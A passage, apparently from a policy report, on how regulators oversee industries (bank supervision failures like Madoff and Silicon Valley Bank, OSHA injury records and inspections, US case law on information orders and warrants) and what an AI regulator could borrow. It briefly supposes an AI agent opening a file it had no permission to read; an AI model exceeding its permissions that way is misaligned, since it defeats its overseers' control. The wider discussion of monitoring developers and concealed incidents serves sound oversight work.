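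The lenders kept filing reports throughout this period, and the reports made them look safer. Their reported capital ratios rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points relative to lenders elsewhere. But accounting rules let them count some doubtful items as capital, including goodwill and losses they had not yet recognised. Without those items, their capital ratio fell by about one percentage point. Kandrac and Schlusche calculated this from the same filings, so supervisors could have done so too if they had had the time.

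The oil boom and bust in Texas during these years is the obvious alternative explanation. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, because neither state produced much oil, and found the same pattern. They also found no such increase in the five states among similar commercial banks, which had a different supervisor. In a rough calculation that they call naive, they attribute about 24 extra failures to the loss of supervision and estimate that these cost the insurance fund $5.4 billion.

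This is the best evidence in the section that inspection changes behaviour, but it comes from an extreme case. Almost the whole staff left at once, just after Congress had allowed these lenders to enter kinds of lending they did not understand. Because supervision nearly stopped, the case provides little evidence of what a regulator gains by going from twenty inspectors to thirty.

Smaller differences in attention also seem to matter. Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, and a bank that is among the largest in one district may not be in another. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser matched banks that were among the largest in their district with similar banks elsewhere that were not. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, without growing more slowly or earning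 less. *Bank Supervision* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2020), a review of the wider research, also finds that closer supervision reduces risk-taking, though researchers agree less about whether it has drawbacks.

### Madoff: nobody called the clearing house

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones while telling them that he was buying and selling shares and options for them. He confessed in December 2008. By then the SEC had received six substantial complaints about him since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations, according to its inspector general in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009).

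The best-known complaint about Madoff reached the SEC in several versions, starting in 2000. The 2005 version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs, including that his returns were impossibly steady and that he claimed to trade more options than the market could supply.

Checking would have been simple. A genuine share trade leaves records outside the firm that makes it, because someone else is on the other side and a clearing house has to move the shares. In the United States, most shares sit with the Depository Trust Company, which records how many each broker holds. If Madoff's customers owned what their statements listed, its records would have matched. The SEC never made the comparison, although it came close several times:

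| When | What the SEC's staff did | What they left undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Asked for Depository Trust records | Got them from Madoff instead of from the company itself |
| 2004–05, one examination | Drafted a letter asking a body that oversaw brokers for trading data | Never sent it, because the data would take too long to review |
| 2004–05, another examination | Asked a bank that Madoff said cleared his trades | Did not follow up when it reported no activity |
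| 2006 investigation | Asked whether he held options on a certain date | Took no further step on learning that he held none |

In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices ran nearly identical examinations of Madoff's firm at the same time without knowing about each other. One team found out when Madoff mentioned that the other already had the documents it wanted. Both teams were fairly inexperienced and concentrated on whether he was trading ahead of his customers' orders, a different offence from the fraud he was committing. When they caught him in contradictions, they asked him to explain them.

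In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his Depository Trust account number, but they did not call the company. The ABA Journal reported that he later told the inspector general's office he had expected them to call on Monday morning and catch him.

The SEC had enough power, but its staff lacked experience and a habit of checking with outsiders, and nobody put together what different offices had learned. Private firms with no power to compel disclosure had looked at the same warning signs and kept their money away. One SEC official had asked the clearing bank and received an answer that should have ended the scheme, but the examiners working under that official testified that they never saw it.

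The examinations also did harm, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and some found this reassuring. An inspection that misses a fraud can therefore leave the public worse off than no inspection, at least if the company can advertise that it was inspected.

Kotz's office was considering a rule that examiners should check with outside parties on a sample of trades whenever someone alleges fraud. The same principle applies to a developer's account of its computing. The developer writes its own training logs, but the companies that supply its chips, rented servers and electricity keep separate records.

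### Silicon Valley Bank: 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups. During the boom of 2020 and 2021, it took in deposits very quickly and invested much of the money in long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost market value because new ones paid more. Most of the bank's deposits were above the $250,000 that federal insurance covers, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023, they withdrew more than $40 billion. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) records that California's regulator took over the bank the next day. A summary of that review by beSpacific gives an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of $16.1 billion.

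The parent company disclosed the losses publicly. Its 10-K for 2022 showed that the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their book value, while its equity was about $16 billion. The supervisors also had considerable private information, and the Federal Reserve's account of its own work describes what they did with it.

| Date | What the supervisors did |
|---|---|
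| February 2021 | Began moving the bank, now above $100 billion, into the programme for large banks, without a plan or a new team ready |
| May 2021 | The old team rated the bank satisfactory overall and strong on liquidity |
| November 2021 | The new team issued six findings on liquidity; around this time it considered a "deficient" rating for governance but put it off |
| May 2022 | Issued urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
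| August 2022 | Lowered the ratings, and soon began planning a memorandum of understanding |
| December 2022 | Warned senior officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year |
| 10 March 2023 | The memorandum was still a draft |

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings on the day it failed, not counting four on consumer rules. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reported that other banks had around ten. The list is less damning than the total, which is often cited as evidence that the regulator knew and did nothing. At least a dozen of the findings concerned computer systems and data security. Only one, from November 2022, concerned interest-rate risk, the main cause of the bank's failure. Supervisors still rated the bank's sensitivity to market movements satisfactory after the August downgrade, and they were planning to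 lower that rating when the bank failed.

The Federal Reserve's (2023) review, published seven weeks later, concludes that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become and did not do enough about the weaknesses they had found. They knew in 2021 that the bank was badly prepared for a rush of withdrawals but did too little about it. They were also slow to see how much the bonds would matter, and pressing the bank harder to close the existing findings might have fixed only problems such as weak passwords, not the risk from the bonds.

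The delays had several causes. The new team hesitated to call the bank deficient in late 2021 because its predecessors had called it satisfactory a few months earlier. Staff also told the reviewers that, after a change of policy, they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before criticising one, though no written rule required this. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its large-bank programme from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Between 2016 and 2022 the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent.

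The Federal Reserve was reviewing itself, under a vice chair who had arrived in 2022 and could criticise his predecessor's policies more comfortably than his own. The inspector general's office, which is more independent, also found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's risks. The internal checks had given no warning, and the Federal Reserve's Board in Washington rated the San Francisco office's supervision of large banks "strong" in its annual assessment for 2022.

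Bank supervisors more often have trouble acting on failing banks than identifying them. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, find that American supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. During the 2008 financial crisis, stricter supervision made troubled banks admit more of their losses and pay out less in dividends, and led to faster closures. Even with excellent reports, a regulator needs deadlines for acting on them and some protection for officials who want to act early.

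### Are the examiners on the banks' side?

Kotz's office searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people. It found plenty of incompetence but no evidence that any connection between Madoff and the SEC had influenced the examinations. Critics often blame failures like these on regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they supervise. Madoff's case seemed to fit because he sat on SEC advisory committees and an SEC official had married his niece.

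A single investigation cannot show whether leniency is common. Finding out requires two examiners to rate the same bank. Under American law, federal and state supervisors come close to this by taking turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule that does not depend on the bank's condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) uses this rotation to compare federal and state supervisors, based on examinations between 1996 and 2010 of state banks with less than $10 billion in assets.

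Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, and the state examiners then reversed some of the cuts. The same banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal supervisors. They used the same form and followed the same rules under both, so the figures they reported depended partly on who would check them.

When state supervisors were more lenient with a bank than federal officials were, the bank was more likely to get into severe trouble later. This suggests that the state supervisors had been overlooking real problems, not simply that the federal officials had been too harsh.

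The reasons are harder to establish. In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences. In the 2013 version, they reported no support for corruption as an explanation, including the theory that examiners are lenient with banks because they hope to work for them. They pointed instead to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. An official who gives a lenient rating for fear that a harsh one will cut off credit to local businesses is not corrupt, but the bank benefits in much the same way.

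Examiners seem to do better work close to the bank, provided that someone with different loyalties occasionally looks at the same books. In *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage studied banks whose nearest supervisory office had closed. Those banks took more risks afterwards and failed more often in 2008 and 2009. Nearby supervisors had made them set aside money for bad loans sooner.

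AI developers do not yet have a second examiner. New York has put its financial regulator, which has long experience of examining banks, in charge of its new law. But no other agency will be rating the same companies on the same evidence, so it will be harder to tell if the regulator is too lenient or too harsh.

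## Workplace injury records and inspections since 1970

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the workplace safety law that Congress passed in 1970, has far too few inspectors to keep permanent teams at workplaces, as bank supervisors can at the largest American banks. *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* (Gaulin, 2026) cites figures from the union federation AFL-CIO that put the number of federal and state inspectors at 1,651 for 12 million workplaces. The 618 federal inspectors would need 191 years to visit every workplace in their jurisdiction once. OSHA therefore requires employers to record injuries and uses those records to help decide where to send inspectors. It has also chosen some inspections at random, which has let economists measure their effects.

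### What employers record and report

Most employers with more than ten workers must keep a log of injuries and illnesses at each site, unless OSHA considers their industry low-risk. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 83 percent of employers were generally exempt. An injury belongs in the log if the worker lost consciousness, missed work, moved to other duties or needed medical treatment beyond first aid. The employer writes down the worker's name, the date, what happened and how many days the worker was away or on restricted duties.

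Each year the employer totals the entries in the injury log and records them in a summary. A company executive must certify that they have examined the log and reasonably believe the summary is correct and complete. The employer posts the summary where staff can see it from February to April. Workplaces with at least 250 workers, and many smaller ones in riskier industries, also send the summary to OSHA electronically. Since 2024, workplaces with 100 or more workers in the most hazardous industries have also had to send details of individual injuries.

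An employer must report a death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or an injury that puts a worker in the hospital within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule took effect in 2015, and employers sent about 10,400 reports of severe injuries in the first year. OSHA thought employers might be reporting only half of such injuries. For most of the reports it received, OSHA asked the employer to investigate and write back, and did not send an inspector.

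Workers' complaints can also lead to inspections. Federal OSHA inspected after about 40 percent of formal complaints and 20 percent of informal ones, according to somewhat older figures in *10 Facts About the State of Workplace Safety in the US*, from the American Society of Safety Professionals. Complaints, deaths and referrals from other agencies take priority over planned inspections, but planned inspections were 59 percent of the 39,323 conducted in the 2007 fiscal year.

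An OSHA inspector normally arrives unannounced, and anyone who warns an employer without permission can go to prison for up to six months. Employers can insist on a warrant, but most let the inspector in without one. Like the British mill inspectors of 1833, the inspector can look around, read the records and question workers in private.

### Fines and staff

In 2026, OSHA can fine an employer up to $16,550 for a serious violation and up to $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one, according to Gilmore's *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update* (2026). An employer who fails to fix a hazard on time can owe another $16,550 a day, generally for no more than 30 days. The maximums have not risen since 2025, because the law ties the annual increase to the October price index and a government shutdown stopped statisticians from producing it. Discounts for small employers can bring the fine for a serious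 violation down to $1,085.

OSHA lost more than 180 federal inspectors in the year to September 2025. Its head wanted to start filling 180 vacancies, Bloomberg Law reported in *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026). Between April and September 2025, OSHA did 20 percent fewer inspections than a year earlier and cited employers for over 40 percent fewer wilful violations. Bloomberg Law's *Warren Probes Work Safety Agency Over Enforcement Decline* (2026) attributes these two figures to data given confidentially to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Like the mill inspectors' conviction counts, the fall in wilful violations does not show whether employers are behaving better.

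The Labor Department's inspector general has pointed to missing employer injury data and to nearly 500 OSHA inspections that the law may have barred, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026).

### What a random inspection does

Inspectors usually visit workplaces where people have been hurt, so inspected workplaces look dangerous. Their injury rates also tend to fall afterwards even if the inspection had no effect, because a terrible year is often partly bad luck. Comparing injury rates before and after a visit is therefore weak evidence that the inspection worked.

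California's own safety agency avoided this problem by randomly choosing some workplaces in hazardous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the agency did not choose. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent relative to the others, and injury costs fell by 26 percent (Blanding, *OSHA Inspections*, 2012).

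Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the study had found no effect of inspections on employment or wages and no reduction in sales or credit ratings. These results count against the concern that inspections make companies safer by making them less competitive. A study of this size could miss a small loss of jobs, but a large one is unlikely. The 26 percent figure is also somewhat uncertain, because a few very expensive injuries can greatly change the total cost.

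The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, the insurance claims for medical bills and lost wages, rather than from employers' logs. An inspection can change how carefully an employer keeps its log. If a visit scared an employer into recording injuries it used to leave out, the log would show more injuries even though the workplace was becoming safer.

The workplaces that California did not choose for inspection still knew that an inspector might come, so the study measures the effect of one more inspection rather than the effect of having inspectors at all. The Texas savings and loan case comes closer to measuring the latter, because nearly all the supervisors there left at once.

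Inspections under a larger federal programme, Site-Specific Targeting, had a similar effect. The programme sent inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. OSHA allocated some of these inspections at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent. That implies about 27 serious injuries per workplace over five years without an inspection.

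This second study used injury figures that employers reported themselves, so in principle the inspected employers could have learned to hide injuries instead of preventing them. The compensation claims in California make this less plausible, since they fell by nearly the same amount.

### Choosing where to go

A high injury rate does not always make a workplace the best one to inspect. Suppose OSHA can visit only one of three hypothetical workplaces:

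| | Workers | Serious injuries expected in a year | Injuries per 100 workers | Injuries a visit would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 50 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| Warehouse | 800 | 40 | 5 | 3 |
| Meat plant | 600 | 36 | 6 | 4 |

An official who inspects the workplace with the highest injury rate goes to the foundry and prevents one injury, while one who inspects the workplace with the most injuries goes to the warehouse and prevents three. Inspecting the meat plant would prevent the most injuries, perhaps because its managers could fix its main hazards cheaply, but to choose it the official would have to predict the effect of the visit, which nobody can observe in advance.

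Johnson and colleagues used machine learning on past data to predict how many injuries each workplace would have and how many an inspection would prevent. They calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries could have prevented nearly as many. This is encouraging for an agency with limited resources, because injuries are much easier to predict than the effect of an inspection.

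The gain was calculated from past inspections, and OSHA might not achieve all of it. Employers could learn how the formula scores them and adjust their filings. Those with low scores might also take less care if they knew that no inspector was coming. A regulator that uses such a formula still needs some random visits, both to keep these employers careful and to check its predictions.

### One press release and 210 inspections

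OSHA can also influence employers it never visits. In 2009 it began sending local media and trade publications press releases about workplaces with large fines. The threshold was $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*.

An employer fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first got a press release, so the threshold created something like an experiment. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used it to study other workplaces after OSHA publicised a violation, and found that they complied substantially better with the rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

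Press releases could not replace OSHA's inspectors, because each one depended on an inspector finding a violation serious enough for a large fine. The effect of the releases may have been stronger in 2009 than it would be today. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid a costly reaction from their own workers, and according to the American Economic Association's account of his research, weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect. Workers on social media might make up for some of this, though Johnson left that question to future research.

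### Injuries that never reach the log

All of this depends on employers recording injuries honestly, and many don't. The GAO reviewed the problem in the late 1980s and found that about a quarter of employers in two studies had recorded too few injuries or illnesses. Its 2009 audit looked at how OSHA checked the records.

OSHA then collected injury data from about 80,000 workplaces a year, out of roughly 130,000 in high-hazard industries. It audited the records of about 250. A contractor that analysed three years of these audits found the records more than 90 percent accurate, and OSHA cited this result to defend its use of the data.

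The audits did not justify so much confidence. Inspectors mostly compared the log with medical records, accident reports and compensation papers supplied by the employer. The only independent evidence came from interviews with workers, which inspectors held in only about half the audits, usually with fewer workers than the procedures recommended. An inspector might ask about an injury two and a half years after it happened, when many workers had left and others had forgotten.

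GAO also surveyed doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who specialised in workplace health. More than a third said that a company official or a worker had asked them for inadequate treatment that would keep an injury out of the log. Some 53 percent had felt pressure from company officials to play down an injury or illness, and 47 percent had felt it from workers. One described a manager who took an injured worker from provider to provider until one would certify that the worker needed only first aid.

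Employers sometimes leave injuries and illnesses out of their logs without intending to deceive. Many of the people who keep the logs confuse OSHA's rules with the different rules for insurance claims. Long-term illnesses are also hard to trace to a job, especially when they appear years later.

Researchers have tried to measure the gap by matching employers' reports with other records. Suppose employers report 600 injuries in a county and insurers have claims for 500, with 300 injuries on both lists. Employers have reported 60 percent of the injuries the insurers know about. If they report other injuries at the same rate, their 600 reports are 60 percent of the true total, or about 1,000. The two lists together contain 800 injuries, so about 200 would be on neither.

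The weak point of the estimate is the assumption that an injury's appearance on one list is unrelated to its appearance on the other. An employer who hides an injury from OSHA may well discourage the insurance claim too. In that case the lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low.

In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (2006), Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues matched several sets of Michigan records and found that the national survey of employers missed 61 percent of work-related injuries and illnesses, or up to 68 percent after estimating the cases missing from every list. Some of the gap in such comparisons comes from differences between the records. Government statisticians traced some of it to insurance claims for injuries that involved no days off work and to claims that arrived after the end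 of the year.

The AFL-CIO estimates the true number of injuries and illnesses in private industry at 5.0 to 7.5 million a year, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. That is two to three times the roughly 2.5 million that employers reported for 2024. As a union federation, the AFL-CIO has an interest in a high estimate, but the Michigan results suggest that the range is at least plausible.

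Underreporting also makes it hard to judge whether OSHA's programmes work. Reported injuries fell from 8.8 per 100 full-time workers in 1990 to 4.2 in 2007, and officials have often cited this as evidence that they do. But factory jobs were disappearing over the same period, OSHA changed its recording rules in 2002, and employers may have become better at keeping injuries out of their records.

### When a low number is worth money

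The more uses injury records have, the more an employer gains by falsifying them. OSHA uses injury rates to choose inspection targets, customers use them to compare contractors, and some companies use them to award bonuses. Employers also worry that recorded injuries will raise their insurance costs.

To compare workplaces of different sizes, OSHA multiplies the number of injuries by 200,000 and divides the result by the total hours worked. A hundred full-time workers put in about 200,000 hours a year, so the result is the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers. Suppose a warehouse has 80 full-time workers, who work 160,000 hours a year. If six of them are injured badly enough to miss work, its rate is 7.5. If OSHA plans to inspect warehouses with a rate above 6, the manager can avoid a planned inspection by getting two of the six injuries treated as first aid and keeping those workers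 at their normal jobs. This lowers the rate to 5.0 and may also earn the manager a safety bonus.

OSHA learned about this incentive in the 1980s. Under a policy it adopted in 1981, an inspector on a planned visit to a factory checked the injury log first and left if the rate of injuries causing lost workdays was below the national average for manufacturing. An employer could therefore cut an inspection short by underreporting injuries. In 1987 OSHA proposed a fine of $2.59 million against the meatpacker IBP, which it accused of leaving more than 1,000 injuries and illnesses off its records at a Nebraska plant.

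Workers also have reasons not to report injuries. Two-thirds of the health practitioners in GAO's survey had seen workers who feared punishment for reporting an injury. Half knew of incentive programmes that rewarded workers when few people got hurt, so that one worker's report could lose the whole team its reward. Most thought these programmes encouraged safe behaviour, but more than three-quarters also believed that workers sometimes hid injuries because of them.

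Several rules encourage accurate reporting. The executive's signature makes one identifiable person responsible for the summary. Workers can ask to see the log and may notice missing injuries, since they know who got hurt. The 1970 Act forbids employers to punish workers who report injuries, although a worker has only 30 days to complain. A 2016 rule lets OSHA act against such an employer even if no worker complains. Bonuses for low injury rates remain legal as long as they do not discourage reporting, but it is difficult to tell when they do.

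OSHA's newer inspection plans also include some workplaces that filed no data and a random sample of those that reported low rates. This is probably the best of the countermeasures, because a suspiciously good record no longer rules out an inspection. After GAO's audit, OSHA also agreed to interview workers during every records audit and to do the audits sooner.

In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that OSHA has only six months to cite an employer for failing to record an injury. OSHA issued a rule in 2016 to get around the decision, but Congress overturned the rule the following year. An audit that examines an injury two and a half years after it happened can still correct the record, but it will usually be too late for a fine.

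### What an AI regulator could borrow

Research on targeting inspections is the least useful part of OSHA's experience for AI regulation. Targeting is valuable when there are millions of workplaces, enough injuries to count and too few inspectors. There are few large AI developers. If there were 20 and a regulator had 60 examiners, three could work on each company all year. The regulator would have more trouble finding 60 people who understood the systems than deciding which company to visit.

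An AI regulator would also struggle to measure the effect of its inspections the way Levine and colleagues measured California's. Suppose the 20 companies have ten serious incidents a year between them. A 9 percent fall would be less than one incident, while chance would typically move the total up or down by about three. It could take decades to tell whether the inspections had worked, and the technology would have changed greatly by then.

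Incident counts from AI developers would be less informative than workplace injury counts. A broken arm counts as an injury in any factory, though people still argue about what counts as first aid. If an AI agent opens a file that it had no permission to read and then stops, one developer might call this an incident and another might call it a normal test result. A developer that monitors its models closely would also find more incidents than one that hardly looks, so a regulator that treated a low count as a sign of safety would reward poor monitoring.

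OSHA's experience with incentives applies more directly to AI developers. If a developer's managers earn bonuses for a low number of incidents, or if every report brings an unpleasant investigation, employees will find reasons not to classify events as incidents. A regulator can reduce this by inspecting developers that report nothing, penalising concealment more heavily than the incident, and asking developers how they pay the people who decide what to report.

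Fines on OSHA's scale would not help much. New York requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to register, and OSHA's maximum fine for a wilful violation is about 0.03 percent of that amount. Publicity might work better, especially if Johnson is right that employers fear their own workers' reaction, because skilled AI researchers can easily find other jobs. OSHA's press releases described violations that inspectors had found, so an AI regulator could publish similar findings while keeping routine filings confidential.

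A regulator would find it harder to check for unreported AI incidents than for unreported injuries. A worker's injury often leaves a record with a hospital or an insurer, and a customer harmed by an AI system may have a record of it. But when something goes wrong with a model that only the developer's staff use, there may be no outside record to check against the developer's reports. The regulator would then have to interview the engineers before they changed jobs or forgot what happened.

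## What courts allow a regulator to demand and enter

American courts protect a company far less against orders to hand over information than against officials entering its premises. An agency can require a report from a company it does not suspect of anything, but it usually needs a warrant to enter private premises if the owner refuses. Both rules come from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on "probable cause", normally a good reason to expect evidence of an offence. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, also matters because a law that requires a company to file a report compels it to speak.

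### Orders for information

In the early 1920s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, demanded every letter and telegram the American Tobacco Company had exchanged with its wholesale customers in 1921. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the demand in *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected to "fishing expeditions into private papers" in the hope that something would turn up, but he decided the case by reading the statute narrowly. It gave the FTC access to documentary evidence, so the FTC had to show some ground for thinking the papers contained evidence. Holmes left open whether Congress could authorise such searches if it did so explicitly.

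The U.S. Supreme Court loosened the rule in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946). The federal official who enforced the minimum wage law had subpoenaed the records of two newspaper publishers to find out whether the law covered them and whether they were breaking it. The publishers argued that he first had to prove the law covered them. The court disagreed, because Congress had given him the job of investigating that question. It was enough that Congress had authorised the investigation for a purpose within its power and that the documents were relevant, so he did not need probable cause in the usual sense.

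This partly solves the circular problem that Kwon and Casper found with models used only inside a company. A statute modelled on the wage law would let the regulator demand compute records to find out whether a developer had crossed the threshold.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) went further. A court had ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and they had filed reports on how they had complied. Four years later the FTC ordered them to report again, with a complete statement of their prices and terms of sale since January 1944. It had no evidence that anyone had resumed the old practices. Two companies refused, and the FTC sued them for $100 a day.

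Justice Robert Jackson ruled for the FTC even while assuming, for the sake of argument, that it was fishing for evidence of wrongdoing. He wrote that courts cannot go fishing because they exist to decide disputes, but that an agency is more like a grand jury, which can investigate merely to make sure nobody is breaking the law. Even "official curiosity" was a sufficient reason. Under the resulting test, which still governs, a court will enforce an order if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

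Suppose a statute lets a regulator investigate large training runs, and the regulator turns to Tarnfield, the fictional developer with the unexplained chips. It could order Tarnfield to list every run since January above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, with dates and chip counts, without having to explain why it picked Tarnfield. Tarnfield could much more easily resist an order for every message its engineers had sent since January, because most of the messages would have nothing to do with training. Tarnfield should complain to the regulator before going to court. The salt companies never asked the FTC to narrow its order, and Jackson counted this against them in his opinion.

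Tarnfield's best defence today would be that no agency has the authority to ask. Congress has passed no general AI reporting law, and the 2023 executive order had to rely on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute about industrial supply. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists administrative law as one of three main litigation risks for AI rules. That risk grew in 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright* to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The FTC still has the power it used against the salt companies, and in January 2024 it used that power to question five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about their AI investments and partnerships. The statute covers a corporation's "organization, business, conduct, practices, and management", which seems broad enough for a question about chips, though the FTC's job is to protect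 competition and consumers rather than prevent catastrophes.

Courts also limit what an agency can call a report. One of the salt companies warned that the FTC might next make carmakers file automobiles, and the court agreed that this would go too far. A developer could make the same argument against an order to file a model's parameters. But the limit depends on what Congress meant by "report" in each law, so a statute that named parameters, as the 2025 Senate bill does, would largely answer the objection. A free-speech objection might not help the developer either, since *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its parameters.

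### Asking the cloud company

The SEC could have caught Madoff by asking a third party for his trading records. For an AI developer that rents its chips, the equivalent third party is a cloud company. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines what the government could require such companies to disclose about their customers.

Whether a regulator needs a warrant depends largely on the kind of record. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the police did not need one for a list of the numbers a suspect had dialled, because he had given those numbers to the telephone company. Lu expects courts to treat the amount of compute a customer buys, and the logs of its use, in the same way. The customer's training data is different, especially if the customer has encrypted it and kept the key. No court has settled how to treat such data. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting something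 does not create a right to privacy in it, but more recent Supreme Court decisions about mobile phones have protected privacy more than he predicted.

A law that made cloud companies search their customers' data could also make them agents of the government, and their searches would then have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. A rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would probably have avoided this, because it required cloud companies to report certain foreign customers' training runs that they knew about, but not to look for them.

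Cloud companies often cannot see what their customers are running, because the big providers sell services designed to keep their own staff out. Lu argues that forcing them to write software to break in would be compelled speech. This claim is more doubtful, because courts have protected computer code that expresses ideas, but many distinguish it from code that merely does a job. The closest test came in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got in another way before the courts had to decide. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) suggest in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* that chips could instead record a few facts, such as whether a training run had passed a threshold, without exposing the training data, though they still expect companies to object to a government monitor on their hardware.

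### Getting through the door

San Francisco prosecuted Roland Camara for refusing to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant, and Seattle prosecuted Norman See for keeping a fire inspector out of his locked warehouse. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled for both men, holding that the inspectors needed warrants. But in *Camara* it also made those warrants easier to get by allowing them without suspicion of a particular building, as long as the city chose buildings by reasonable standards, such as their age or the time since the last inspection.

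OSHA lost a similar case in 1978. The owner of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho, turned away an OSHA inspector. Nobody had complained about the business; it had come up in OSHA's selection process. In *Marshall v. Barlow's*, the Supreme Court held that the owner could refuse to admit an inspector who had no warrant. OSHA could get a warrant by showing that it had chosen the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, and it could apply without telling the owner, so the visit would still be a surprise.

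The warrant requirement has an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners know when they enter the business that inspectors will come. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed inspectors into mines without a warrant under a law that required at least four visits a year to underground mines and two to surface mines. *New York v. Burger* (1987) extended the exception to a Brooklyn junkyard where police had found stolen cars. Under *Burger*, the industry must be closely regulated, the government must have a substantial interest in regulating it, and inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The law must also substitute for a warrant by telling owners what to expect and limiting what inspectors can do.

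*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made the exception harder to use. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The court struck this down five to four because the hotelier had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before facing a penalty. It also refused to treat hotels as a closely regulated industry, noting that it had recognised only four in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

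No court has applied the *Burger* test to an AI developer. The government would have most trouble showing that the industry is closely regulated. Its best argument is that the Court in *Dewey* considered how thorough the mining rules were, not only how old, so a statute that licensed large data centres and scheduled regular inspections could bring those centres within the exception. It could add that the Court in *Patel* distinguished hotels partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public. The developer would answer that hotels have been regulated for centuries and still did not qualify, while AI companies have had hardly any rules of their own. The developer has the stronger argument today, particularly for its offices, which look much like those of any software company.

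The government's interest would be easier to prove. Judges seldom second-guess a legislature on public safety, and the AI agent incidents of 2026 have weakened any argument from a developer that catastrophic risk is speculative. The government's interest covers the offices as well as the data centre, since staff in the offices decide how the chips are used.

Whether officials need to enter without a warrant depends on what they are looking for. Nobody can hide 60,000 chips in the time it takes to get a warrant, and the electricity company will have a record of the power they used. But an engineer can stop a training run or delete a log in seconds, so the government's case is strongest for the logs in a data centre. The developer can reply that a judge can issue a warrant without the developer being warned, as in *Barlow's*, and that the law can punish anyone who destroys a log. This reply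 is even stronger for offices, because most of what inspectors would want there is documents, which they can get with an information order.

A statute could probably limit inspections of a data centre enough to satisfy a court. It could allow two visits a year, during working hours, to count chips, read power meters and copy the logs that show which jobs ran and for how long. A company that rents out its machines would object that inspectors might see its customers' data, so the statute would have to keep inspectors away from the contents of the machines. Such limits are much harder to write for an office, where papers about a dangerous model may sit beside legal advice and somebody's medical records.

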